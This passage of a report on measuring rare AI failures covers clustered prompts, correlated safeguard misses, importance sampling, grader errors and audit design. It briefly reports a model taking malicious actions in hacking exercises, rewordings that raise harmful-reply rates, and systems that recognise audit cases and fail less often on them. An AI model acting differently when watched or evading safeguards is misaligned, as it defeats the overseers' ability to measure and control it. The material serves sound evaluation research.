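The formula for a second failure also suggests a method that needs fewer prompts. Testers run a large random sample from the target distribution, then run fresh prompts from the same group as each failure. The share of fresh prompts that fail, averaged over the original failures, estimates ρ + (1−ρ)p, which is almost equal to ρ when p is small. In the example, 100,000 random prompts would produce about 10 failures. If testers ran 100 fresh prompts for each, about 10 of those 1,000 prompts would fail, giving the correct value of 1%.

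Both methods need groups, but real prompts don't come with group labels. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes forming groups from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It treats prompts with similar embeddings as equally likely to succeed. This is reasonable for exam questions, but an attacker can use the same trick with any topic, so two prompts that fail for the same reason may have very different meanings.

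Developers rarely publish the information needed to calculate ρ for dangerous behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found that none reported how much failures cluster. In the hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs under one set of instructions and 2 of 500 under another. Treating the two sets of instructions as equally common groups gives a rough estimate for ρ of about 0.06, but the equal weights are arbitrary.

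More data exist on ordinary mistakes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares two standard errors (estimates of how much a score would vary from sample to sample) for Anthropic models on three tests. One treats every question as independent, and the other allows for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error that allows for related questions was 3.05 times as large as the other. If the groups are of equal size, ρ can be calculated from this ratio and the number of questions per group.

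In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) studied the difference between two models' scores on each question of MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked AI models to rate the same items ten times each and measured how much their errors repeated.

| Source | What varies | Groups | ρ |
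|---|---|---|---|
| Kotawala | Difference between two models' scores | Subjects in MMLU-Pro | median 0.001, highest 0.036 |
| Miller | Score on RACE-H, a reading test | Questions about one passage | about 0.09 |
| Miller | Score on MGSM, a maths test | One problem in ten languages | about 0.3 |
| Miller | Score on DROP | Questions about one passage | about 0.5 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Errors by an AI grader | Repeated ratings of one item | 0.50 to 0.93 |

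These values differ by a factor of almost a thousand, so they do not support a default for ρ either. Narrow groups, such as questions about one passage, tend to have higher values than broad ones, such as school subjects. Kotawala's figures are probably also low because subtracting one model's score from another's removes much of the difficulty that both models share.

### Related prompts carry less information

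Many safety tests consist of a modest number of templates, each with many variants. If a model resists one variant, it will probably resist the others, so testers learn less from the next variant than from a new template. The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise failure rate. For n prompts in groups of m, it is

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m−1)ρ]

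If 10,000 prompts are made from 500 templates, with 20 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 and the effective sample size is about 1,500. Writing more variants of each template would add little, because the prompts from one template can never count as more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, independent prompts. If the 10,000 prompts were instead made from 5,000 templates, two from each, the effective sample size would be about 7,700.

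Even a small ρ matters when groups are large. MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject, so Kotawala's highest ρ, 0.036, makes the denominator more than 30. Kotawala also checked whether the test had enough questions to separate each pair of adjacently ranked models in the top ten. It had too few for 4 of the 9 pairs assuming the questions were independent, and for 6 when the calculation accounted for the grouping of questions by subject.

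This correction applies when testers choose the groups first and then take several prompts from each. It is unnecessary if they draw every prompt independently from real traffic, because each draw then selects its group independently too. Replaying randomly chosen conversations therefore has an advantage over running a set of templates. However, if testers run each prompt several times, the runs of each prompt form a small group.

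Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic generated five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all. On four of the prompts, the model gave at least one response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 1,640 responses are not independent tests, since the model misbehaved in about half of its responses to one of those four prompts. The report gives the number of prompts with a bad response but not the number of bad responses, so a reader cannot calculate how often a user would receive one.

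Testers also need a margin of error that accounts for variation between groups. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model and advises against putting the effective sample size into the usual formula for independent prompts, because it is only an approximation. The beta-binomial model assumes that failure rates follow a beta distribution across groups and that failures occur independently within each group. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies models of this kind to prompt templates to estimate, from a few runs, how much a system's performance varies with the wording.

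The method for calculating margins of error matters most in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods for clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable margins. With more data, testers can compare the margin from a method that assumes the same correlation in every group with the margin from one that doesn't, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests. If the two differ, some groups may contain much more repetition than others.

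### When two safeguards miss the same requests

Developers often put several safeguards around a model, such as a filter on requests and a monitor on replies, so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that this works best if the safeguards fail independently. If they do, two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will fail together only 1% of the time.

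Suppose instead that two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous requests, and that all the misses fall in the same tenth of those requests. Each safeguard then misses 10% of that tenth. If their misses are independent within it, 1% of the requests in that tenth get past both safeguards, which is 1 in 1,000 of all dangerous requests. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give 1 in 10,000.

The difference between the two answers, 0.0009, is the variance of the miss rate between groups. This is the Wahlund effect from genetics; here, a request that both safeguards miss corresponds to a person with two copies of an allele. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the same mathematics for programs written separately to the same specification. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, they proved that such programs fail independently only if every input is equally likely to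 make them fail.

The variance applies when both safeguards have the same weak spots. If their weak spots differ, the covariance of their miss rates applies instead. It can be negative, as it would be if the two safeguards missed entirely different groups of requests and so never failed together.

Forensic scientists also multiply probabilities when they combine loci, but they have a biological reason to expect the loci to be nearly independent. In a population that mates at random, the association between two unlinked loci halves every generation. In the National Research Council committee's example of a mixed Swiss and Spanish population, one pair of alleles initially occurred together about 4% more often than independence implies, and the excess fell to about 1% by the third generation. No similar process makes the errors of two safeguards independent, and training the safeguards on similar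 data may make their errors more correlated.

AI models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. With ten different models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206, which made the ten votes worth 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

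These results come from general judging tasks, not tests of safeguards, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But they give an auditor reason not to treat a second AI grader as an independent check on the developer's grader. Choosing better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

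A second safeguard can still be worth having. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write a missile-launch program from a specification used in a 1986 experiment with human programmers. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures involved hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

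A single program failed on 387 cases on average. When three programs voted and the majority decided, the average fell by about two-thirds, to 131. Multiplying failure rates, which assumes that the programs fail independently, would have given an average below one. A developer can instead run both safeguards on the same requests and count how often both miss.

### Correcting the average or testing the group

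A system can have a low average failure rate and still fail often on one group of prompts. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) calculated how often an audit would miss such a group. In the example, the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%. The system fails 15% of the time in a group that makes up 1% of traffic and 2% of the time elsewhere, so its overall rate is 2.13%. It has an 85% chance of passing an audit of 400 random cases, because only about four of those cases come from the bad group. It passes an audit of 1,600 cases almost every time. The larger audit protects the group no better, because it only measures the overall rate more precisely, and that rate is below the limit.

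In the same example, a guarantee for the group itself requires 312 cases from that group if an acceptable group is to pass four times out of five. Testers who can pick out the group's prompts directly need only those 312. If they can only sample from traffic as a whole, the total they need is the group's sample divided by its share of traffic, or about 31,200 cases for a group with 1% of the traffic. Guaranteeing several groups requires more cases from each, since every additional group is another chance to pass a bad one by luck.

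The weighted average is enough to estimate the total number of failures across all traffic, and ρ affects only its margin of error. To protect the users in a particular group, testers need that group's own failure rate, which means testing it directly. Recommendation 4.2 likewise calls for θ only when a known subgroup has no database of its own. The National Research Council committee wanted at least several hundred people in such a database.

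Under the beta model, the best estimate for a group combines the group's own results with the overall rate, which counts as much as (1−ρ) ÷ ρ prompts from the group. With a ρ of 0.01, that is 99 prompts, so results from 300 prompts in the group carry about three times as much weight as the overall rate. With a ρ of 0.3, the overall rate counts as much as fewer than three prompts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a model of the same form to plan tests. It runs a small pilot on every task, then assigns more of the remaining runs to the tasks whose results appear most variable.

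Testing a group directly is usually easier for AI than for DNA, because a tester can often write or sample several hundred more prompts of a given kind, while a geneticist studying an isolated village is limited to the people who live there. In the example where a group makes up 1% of traffic and fails 1% of the time, 300 prompts from that group would produce about three failures, while 300 random prompts would almost certainly produce none. When a prompt fails, there is therefore good reason to test more prompts from its group before doing any further calculation.

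A correction based on ρ is most useful when testers can't do this, for example because each task takes an agent several days or because hostile users look like ordinary ones. They would then need to take ρ from similar groups that someone has tested, and to use a high value if those groups vary widely.

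## Estimating rare behaviour

A random sample of 300 prompts can easily contain no failures even if the model fails on one prompt in 10,000. Testers who see no failures therefore need to know how high the failure rate could still be.

### What a test without failures shows

If a model fails with probability r on each of n independent trials, it passes them all with probability (1−r)ⁿ. If no failures are observed, the 95% upper bound on r is the value that makes this probability 5%. At any higher rate, a result with no failures would be less than 5% likely. For large n the bound is almost exactly 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure give a bound of 1 in 1,000, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

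The same formula appears in *Ensuring High Standards of Laboratory Performance*, the chapter on laboratory error in the National Research Council's 1996 report. A laboratory that passes 1,000 proficiency tests (samples with known answers) has an upper bound of 0.30% on its error rate, and one that makes a single mistake in 1,000 tests has a bound of 0.47%. The committee warned that a jury might think the first laboratory much better, although both could have a true error rate of 0.10%. Similarly, two AI models whose results differ by one failure may have the same true failure rate.

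Testers can also turn the result into a likelihood ratio, with two failure rates as the propositions. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 passes all 3,000 trials with probability 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or 97%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 19.5 in favour of the lower rate. A single failure would instead have given a ratio of about 5 in favour of the higher rate. The test hardly distinguishes 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10,000, because a model that fails 1 in 10,000 times would still pass all 3,000 trials 74% of the time.

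A likelihood ratio of 19.5 may not settle a disagreement. A developer who starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the lower rate ends with 78 to 1, while an auditor who starts with 1 to 20 ends with roughly even odds. The National Research Council committee noted that starting odds between 1 to 20 and 20 to 1 usually make no practical difference when a DNA match has a likelihood ratio of 100 million. Testers comparing these two failure rates would need 10,000 trials without a failure to reach a likelihood ratio of even 20,000.

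These figures apply only to the distribution the prompts came from. Of 3,000 prompts from the mild mix in the first section's example, about three are hostile. A model that fails on 1 hostile prompt in 20 would pass all three 86% of the time. The figures also assume independent trials, so 3,000 variants of a few templates support a much weaker conclusion than 3,000 independent prompts.

### Testing hard cases without changing the target

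Testers can learn more from the same number of prompts if they draw the difficult ones more often than the target distribution does, then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Every prompt has an importance weight:

importance weight = probability of the prompt in the target distribution ÷ its probability in the sampling distribution

To estimate the failure rate, testers add up the importance weights of all the failures and divide by the number of prompts run. If they draw a prompt ten times as often as it occurs in the target distribution, each failure on it gets a weight of one tenth. This corrects for the oversampling, so on average the estimate equals the failure rate in that distribution.

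Suppose an auditor runs 100,000 prompts from the harsh mix, and the developer wants the failure rate under the mild mix. They can get it from the auditor's results:

1. Divide each group's share of the mild mix by its share of the harsh mix. For ordinary chat this is 98% ÷ 80%, or 1.225. For coding with credentials it is 1.9% ÷ 19%, and for hostile prompts 0.1% ÷ 1%, both of which equal 0.1.
2. Count the failures in each group and multiply them by the group's importance weight.
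3. Add up the weighted failures and divide by 100,000.

The table uses the average number of failures that the hypothetical model would produce.

| Prompt group | Prompts run | Failures | Importance weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 80,000 | 0.8 | 1.225 | 0.98 |
| Coding with credentials | 19,000 | 19 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Hostile prompts | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 70 | | about 8 |

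One test therefore gives both the auditor's rate of 70 per 100,000 and the developer's rate of 8 per 100,000. It also estimates the developer's rate more precisely than a test on the mild mix, which would need about four times as many prompts to be as precise.

The method fails if the testers never sample a kind of prompt that matters. Without hostile prompts, the estimate in this example would be about 3 per 100,000 however many prompts they ran, and they could not tell from the results that the other 5 per 100,000 were missing.

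Drawing a kind of prompt too seldom causes a less obvious problem. Suppose the auditor cuts ordinary chat to 1% of the test, or 1,000 chats, which gives each chat an importance weight of 98. There is a 99% chance that none of them fails, in which case the estimate is about 7 per 100,000. If one fails, it adds 98 and the estimate rises to about 105. The average over many such tests would still be right, but most estimates would be slightly low and a few far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the testers see plenty of failures.

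Testers also have to know the importance weights. They can reweight one set of results for several assumed shares of hostile prompts, but reweighting doesn't show which share matches real use. An auditor who searches for prompts that break the model usually can't say how probable each one was in the test distribution or in real use, so those prompts can't be included in the weighted sum.

### Rare replies to a given prompt

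If every prompt carries the same small risk of a bad reply, testers can get one by running any prompt often enough, but if only a few prompts cause bad replies, testers have to find those prompts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a fixed query, so their population is all the replies the model could give to that query. They started with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without added jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them drew at least one harmful reply when the model gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

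Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary sampling will almost certainly estimate zero if the reply is rare enough. Angell and colleagues therefore applied importance sampling to the replies:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful replies more likely.
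2. Bring the unsafe version closer to the original to avoid extreme importance weights, for example by letting the original model finish replies that the unsafe version has begun.
3. Generate replies with this version and have a judge model label the harmful ones.
4. Weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it.

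Importance sampling suits replies better than prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every reply it can write, so researchers can calculate the importance weights, but nobody has a formula for the probability that users will type a given prompt. The method requires access to the model's internals, which many outside auditors lack.

On five open models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The comparison cannot confirm their much lower estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion, because even 10,000 replies without a failure only give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

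The probabilities also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to defeat any safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of a harmful reply when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 28% for the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the request in general.

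The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could end up in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate text using only the original model, without an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure.

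### Rare prompts from a defined distribution

Wu and Hilton had earlier studied failures that depend on the prompt in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Their models always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so all the randomness lay in the prompts. These came from eight precisely defined distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words drawn independently. They estimated how often a random prompt makes a small model produce a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

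To measure how often each model produced a given rare token, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution. They then tested estimation methods that were each allowed only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best. It uses the model's internals to search for prompts that favour the token, so it will probably fail when the search finds no prompt that produces it.

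Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a curve to the model's internal values on ordinary prompts and extending it to the rare event, which requires no example of a failure. This was less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this approach for the same range of probabilities. Both papers use an exactly defined population, but it consists of strings that almost nobody would send to a chatbot.

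Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used more realistic prompts. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to obtain instructions for making it. For each query they measured the probability of a harmful reply, mostly using a stand-in such as the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They took the ten highest values in a set of 100 to 1,000 queries, fitted a line to how the highest values grow with the number of queries, and extended the line to sets of up to 90,000.

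These forecasts of the most dangerous query's probability were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. This makes them useful as a warning, given how few queries they need. However, Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so their method doesn't forecast what happens if attackers learn from failed attempts.

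In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define a prompt distribution that works even for models available only through a company's API. Their method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt. The conversion depends on how a second language model, the surrogate, represents tokens. Other researchers can reproduce the distribution with the same surrogate and settings.

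RareTrap reaches rare failures in stages. It runs 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the most severe responses, and makes small changes to them for another 900 runs. It rejects any change that brings the severity below the lowest among the 100 it kept. Then it repeats this with the new set of prompts. Since each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, it multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1 each time.

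Eshra and colleagues used this method to study wasteful behaviour, such as responses of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the length cut-off rose over three stages to 878, 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. About a third of the responses in the last set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 runs. Ordinary sampling would have found about one such response in the same number of runs.

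Changing the surrogate can change the estimate greatly. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced an overlong response to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but to only 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues accept that a new surrogate changes the quantity being measured, and say that none of their figures estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. They can still compare models on equal terms by keeping the surrogate fixed. Their estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases they checked, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

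An auditor and a developer who have agreed on a target distribution could draw prompts from it, as in a deployment simulation, and use the method of Angell and colleagues to estimate the probability of a bad reply to each one. The average of those probabilities would be an estimate of the failure rate in the target distribution. This would save a lot of work if bad replies were rare on many prompts. It would not help with a prompt that occurs once in a million conversations, because a sample of 10,000 would probably not contain it.

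### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

The grader in the first section's example wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses. If it also catches every failure, and the model being tested fails once in 100,000 responses, a million responses produce 10 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so about ten of every eleven flags are false.

Subtracting the expected false flags works only if the testers know the grader's error rate very precisely. In this example the grader flags 11 responses per 100,000. Subtracting 10 gives the correct failure rate of 1 per 100,000, but subtracting 9 would double the estimate and subtracting 11 would reduce it to zero.

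Importance sampling can make the problem worse. If the same grader labels the 100,000 responses from the harsh mix, it adds about 10 false flags to the 70 real failures. Most of the false flags are in ordinary chat, where each has a weight of 1.225, while most of the real failures have a weight of 0.1. After reweighting, the estimate is about 18 per 100,000, and more than half of it is grader error.

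Forensic scientists face a similar problem, since a laboratory can report a match because two people share a profile or because someone mixed up the samples. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, combine the two risks. If m is the match probability and e is the probability that the laboratory reports a match between two different profiles, then

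likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [m + e(1−m)]

With m at 1 in a billion and e at 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio is about 10,000 instead of a billion. If the police found the suspect through a database search and the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 1,000, the final odds are 10 to 1 instead of a million to 1.

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken also warn against assuming that 99% of a laboratory's reported matches are correct because its false-positive rate is 1%. If the odds before testing that a suspect's profile really matches are 1 to 1,000, a reported match has only about 1 chance in 11 of being real. Most of the grader's flags are likewise false because real failures are much rarer than the grader's mistakes.

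In *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, Jonathan Koehler (1996) argued that the likelihood ratio should include laboratory error. Juries hear a laboratory's report of a match, so he wanted the ratio to compare the probability of that report under each proposition. Proficiency tests at dozens of laboratories between 1988 and 1994 suggested ratios in the hundreds or thousands, far below the millions and billions that experts presented in court.

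The National Research Council committee rejected this approach. It reasoned that a jury has to decide whether a particular laboratory made a mistake in a particular case, and that an average error rate doesn't show that. Using an average also penalises careful laboratories and counts mistakes whose causes a laboratory has since fixed. Cellmark, a commercial laboratory, reported two false matches in 125 test samples in 1988 and 1989, changed its procedures, and made no errors in the next 450 tests. The committee therefore considered 2 in 575, or 0.35%, the wrong figure for Cellmark's current risk. It preferred to rely on retesting.

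Koehler replied to arguments of this kind that every laboratory can find a reason to think itself better than average, and they cannot all be right. The committee's own formula supports Koehler, since 450 tests without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 0.66%. Cellmark may well have improved, but its record was too short to prove that its risk had fallen below 0.35%.

Retesting has limits too. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken describe the case of Timothy Durham, whom an Oklahoma jury convicted of rape in 1993 despite eleven alibi witnesses. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA fully from the rapist's and mistook the mixture for one person's profile, which matched Durham's. Later DNA tests cleared him, and he left prison in 1997. But a second laboratory can repeat such a misinterpretation, and no retest can detect contamination that happened before the sample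 was divided.

Koehler is right, as are Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, that a match cannot be stronger evidence than the laboratory's reliability allows. The committee is also right that an average error rate is a rough guide to a single case, but this matters much less for an AI failure rate, because testers want an average over many responses.

The committee's remedy also works well for graders. People can recheck 110 flags from a million responses in a day or two, and unlike a blood sample, the responses cannot run out.

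Rechecking the flagged responses will not reveal failures that the grader missed. Reading a random sample of the other responses helps little. If people read 3,000 of them and find no failures, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the true failure rate in this example. Testing the grader on responses that people have already identified as failures is more efficient. If it catches all 300 in a set of such responses, the testers can put an upper bound of 1% on the share it misses, at least for failures of the same kind.

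## How an auditor and a developer can fix the distribution before testing

Every method for estimating rare failures needs a target distribution, which people have to choose separately. Suppose the auditor and the developer in the three-group example agree that the developer may release its model if fewer than 20 prompts per 100,000 lead to a failure. The failure rate is about 8 per 100,000 under the mild mix, which would allow release, and about 70 under the harsh mix, which would not. If the two parties choose a mix after seeing these numbers, each will find good reasons for the mix that gives the result it wants.

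### Six steps taken from forensic practice

The forensic rules about timing and about reporting several populations suggest a procedure that both parties complete before anyone runs the model on the test prompts:

1. State the decision that the failure rate will inform.
2. Derive the target distribution from that decision.
3. List the prompt groups, their weights, the dates they cover and anything left out.
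4. Freeze the grader.
5. Name a few alternative distributions.
6. Say which distribution governs if they lead to different decisions.

The decision determines which frequencies matter, as the propositions do in a DNA case. It should be as specific as "May the company release the model in its chat product for the next three months?", which concerns the prompts that people will send to that product in those months, whereas "Is the model safe?" is too vague. Deciding whether the company's own staff may use the model as a coding agent requires a different distribution. The limit on failures also depends on the decision, since 20 failures per 100,000 may be tolerable for rude replies but not for help with a biological weapon.

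The target distribution is the prompts the model would receive if the release went ahead. It doesn't depend on which prompts the testers happen to have, just as a DNA reference population doesn't depend on who the suspect is. If the release adds a coding tool, for example, last quarter's chat logs are unsuitable because they contain too little coding. But this definition doesn't settle the share of hostile prompts, which depends on what attackers will do. In court, a judge or jury decides who could have committed the crime, but an auditor and a developer have to settle such questions themselves. They should therefore write down their reasons, none of which should refer to the model's results.

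The agreement should state any exclusions, because a group missing from the list gets a weight of zero in the calculation even if it occurs in real use. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic, for instance, left out every conversation with an attached file. If omitted conversations make up 1% of real use and the model fails on 1 in 50 of them, they add 20 failures per 100,000, which is the whole allowance.

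With a limit this low, the grader's errors can also decide the outcome. The grader in the earlier examples adds about 10 false flags per 100,000 responses. It would report about 18 failures for the mild mix, just under the limit, and about 22 for a model whose true rate is 12, which is over the limit. The parties therefore have to say whether the limit applies to all the grader's flags or only to those that people have confirmed.

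Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an update can change a system's style in ways that affect how well even a frozen grader agrees with a more trusted procedure, such as human review. Lonkar proposes comparing the grader with that procedure on a separate sample for every new version, using instructions that the testers fixed beforehand.

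### Which mix governs

If the parties let the highest failure rate decide, much like giving a court only the match probability most favourable to the defendant, the harsh mix would block the release. The rule works for DNA because there are only a few plausible groups, but anyone can compose a mix of prompts that the model will fail. If hostile prompts make up 0.4% of a mix, they alone contribute 20 failures per 100,000. The parties therefore have to keep the alternatives few and defend each one, much as the National Research Council committee insisted on closely related groups.

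Averaging the two mixes would leave the parties arguing about how much weight to give the harsh mix, because the average is below the limit if that weight is less than about 20% and above the limit otherwise.

It is more useful to give the distributions different jobs. If the mild mix is the best forecast of real use, it can govern the release, while the harsher mixes govern what the developer must do if the forecast turns out to be wrong. The failure rates of the three groups show how wrong it would have to be. If only the share of hostile prompts changes, the model stays within the limit until they reach about 0.34% of traffic. The parties could agree on responses like these:

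| Mix | Coding with credentials | Hostile prompts | Failures per 100,000 | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild mix | 1.9% | 0.1% | about 8 | Release the model |
| More hostile prompts | 1.9% | 0.25% | about 15 | Add safeguards |
| At the limit | 1.9% | 0.34% | about 20 | Restrict access |
| Harsh mix | 19% | 1% | about 70 | Withdraw the model |

This lets the auditor and developer measure after release part of what they would otherwise have to argue about in advance. The measurement will be too low if hostile users are mistaken for ordinary ones, which is a reason to trigger the first response well below the limit.

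The parties also need to agree how certain the result must be. Suppose they require the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be at most 20 per 100,000. A test of 100,000 random prompts from the mild mix then allows up to 12 failures, and this model would pass about 94% of the time. A test of 30,000 prompts allows only one, and the same model would pass about a third of the time. A developer with a good model therefore has a reason to pay for a large test, although oversampling hostile prompts and reweighting would reduce the number of prompts needed.

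Fixing the distribution early is less effective at preventing a biased choice in AI evaluations than in forensic DNA. An analyst who chooses a DNA database before the comparison usually can't tell which choice will help the suspect, but a developer knows before any test that a mix with fewer hostile prompts will almost certainly give a lower failure rate.

### A penalty for declaring a favourable mix

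deVadoss studies what happens when the developer declares the mix and the auditor draws test cases from it. The developer can then raise its chance of passing without improving the model, by declaring more of the prompts that the model handles well. The proposed remedy is a penalty that a regulator calculates later, when real traffic shows what the shares were.

Every real conversation falls into one prompt group. To score the declaration against a conversation, the regulator takes each group's declared share, subtracts 1 if the conversation belongs to that group and 0 if it doesn't, squares the result and adds up the squares. The penalty is the average score over many conversations, multiplied by a penalty weight. The average score works out as

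average score = sum over groups of (declared share − real share)² + a constant

The constant depends only on the real traffic, so the developer pays least by declaring the true shares.

But the developer also wants to pass the audit, so the penalty can't produce complete honesty. A small misstatement raises the chance of passing roughly in proportion to its size, but raises the penalty in proportion to its square. A misstatement one tenth as large gives the developer about a tenth of the benefit for a hundredth of the penalty. Some small misstatement will therefore usually benefit the developer, however large the penalty weight is. The regulator can still limit the size of the misstatement. deVadoss proves an upper limit on how much a developer can understate its failure rate and still benefit, and quadrupling the penalty weight halves that limit.

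deVadoss simulated 500 deployments with eight kinds of use each, giving certification a value of 1 and letting every developer choose its most profitable declaration. The highest acceptable failure rate was 5%.

| Penalty weight | Developers who declared the true mix | Chance that a deployment above the limit passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |
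| 20 | 91.4% | 0.2% |

With a weight of 10, about one developer in eight still misstated the mix, but an unacceptable deployment was hardly more likely to pass than if every developer had been honest.

The penalty would work much less well in the three-group example. In the simulation, failure rates all lay between 1% and 12%, so a tiny group could not account for most of the failures. Suppose hostile prompts are 0.5% of traffic, which makes the true failure rate about 28 per 100,000, but the developer declares 0.1% and adds the difference to ordinary chat. Two shares are then wrong by 0.004 each, and the squared errors add up to only 0.000032. To cancel the benefit of passing the 100,000-prompt test, the penalty weight would have to be about 30,000 times the value of certification.

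A more practical safeguard is to keep each group's failure rate and, after release, recalculate the overall rate using the groups' real shares. In this example, the recalculated rate would be 28 per 100,000, which is over the limit.

Either approach requires someone other than the developer to see the real traffic. deVadoss suggests cloud platforms and app stores for this, but a company that runs its own chat product may hold the only complete logs. deVadoss also leaves open what to do when a model's abilities change its traffic. If a new model is unusually good at coding, more people will use it for coding, and the penalty would apply even though the developer had not hidden the shift.

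### A sealed audit of real traffic

An auditor who can sample real traffic doesn't need the developer to declare a mix. deVadoss describes a sealed audit that works this way. Before the traffic arrives, the auditor secretly picks a random set of positions in the queue, such as the 17th and the 4,052nd conversations. The auditor publishes a commitment, an encoded version of the list that nobody else can read and the auditor can't change later. The model handles all the traffic as usual. Afterwards an independent party grades the selected conversations, and the auditor reveals the list so that anyone can check it against the commitment.

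When the model replies, nothing distinguishes the audited conversations from the others, so it can't behave better in them. The auditor can't replace them with worse ones after seeing the results. The same sample can also be used to score an evaluator's prediction of the failure rate, if it was made before release.

deVadoss calculated the benefit for a system that fails 6% of the time when the limit is 5%. A sealed audit of 400 cases would wrongly pass it 0.2% of the time. If the auditor used separate test cases, and the system recognised all of them and failed 60% less often on them, it would pass 74% of the time. A system that recognised half of them would pass about 9% of the time.

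These results, like those for the penalty, are synthetic. deVadoss tested no language model or working product, and designed the simulations after drafting the propositions they illustrate. The simulations show how large the effects would be under the chosen assumptions, but not whether a real audit could meet them.

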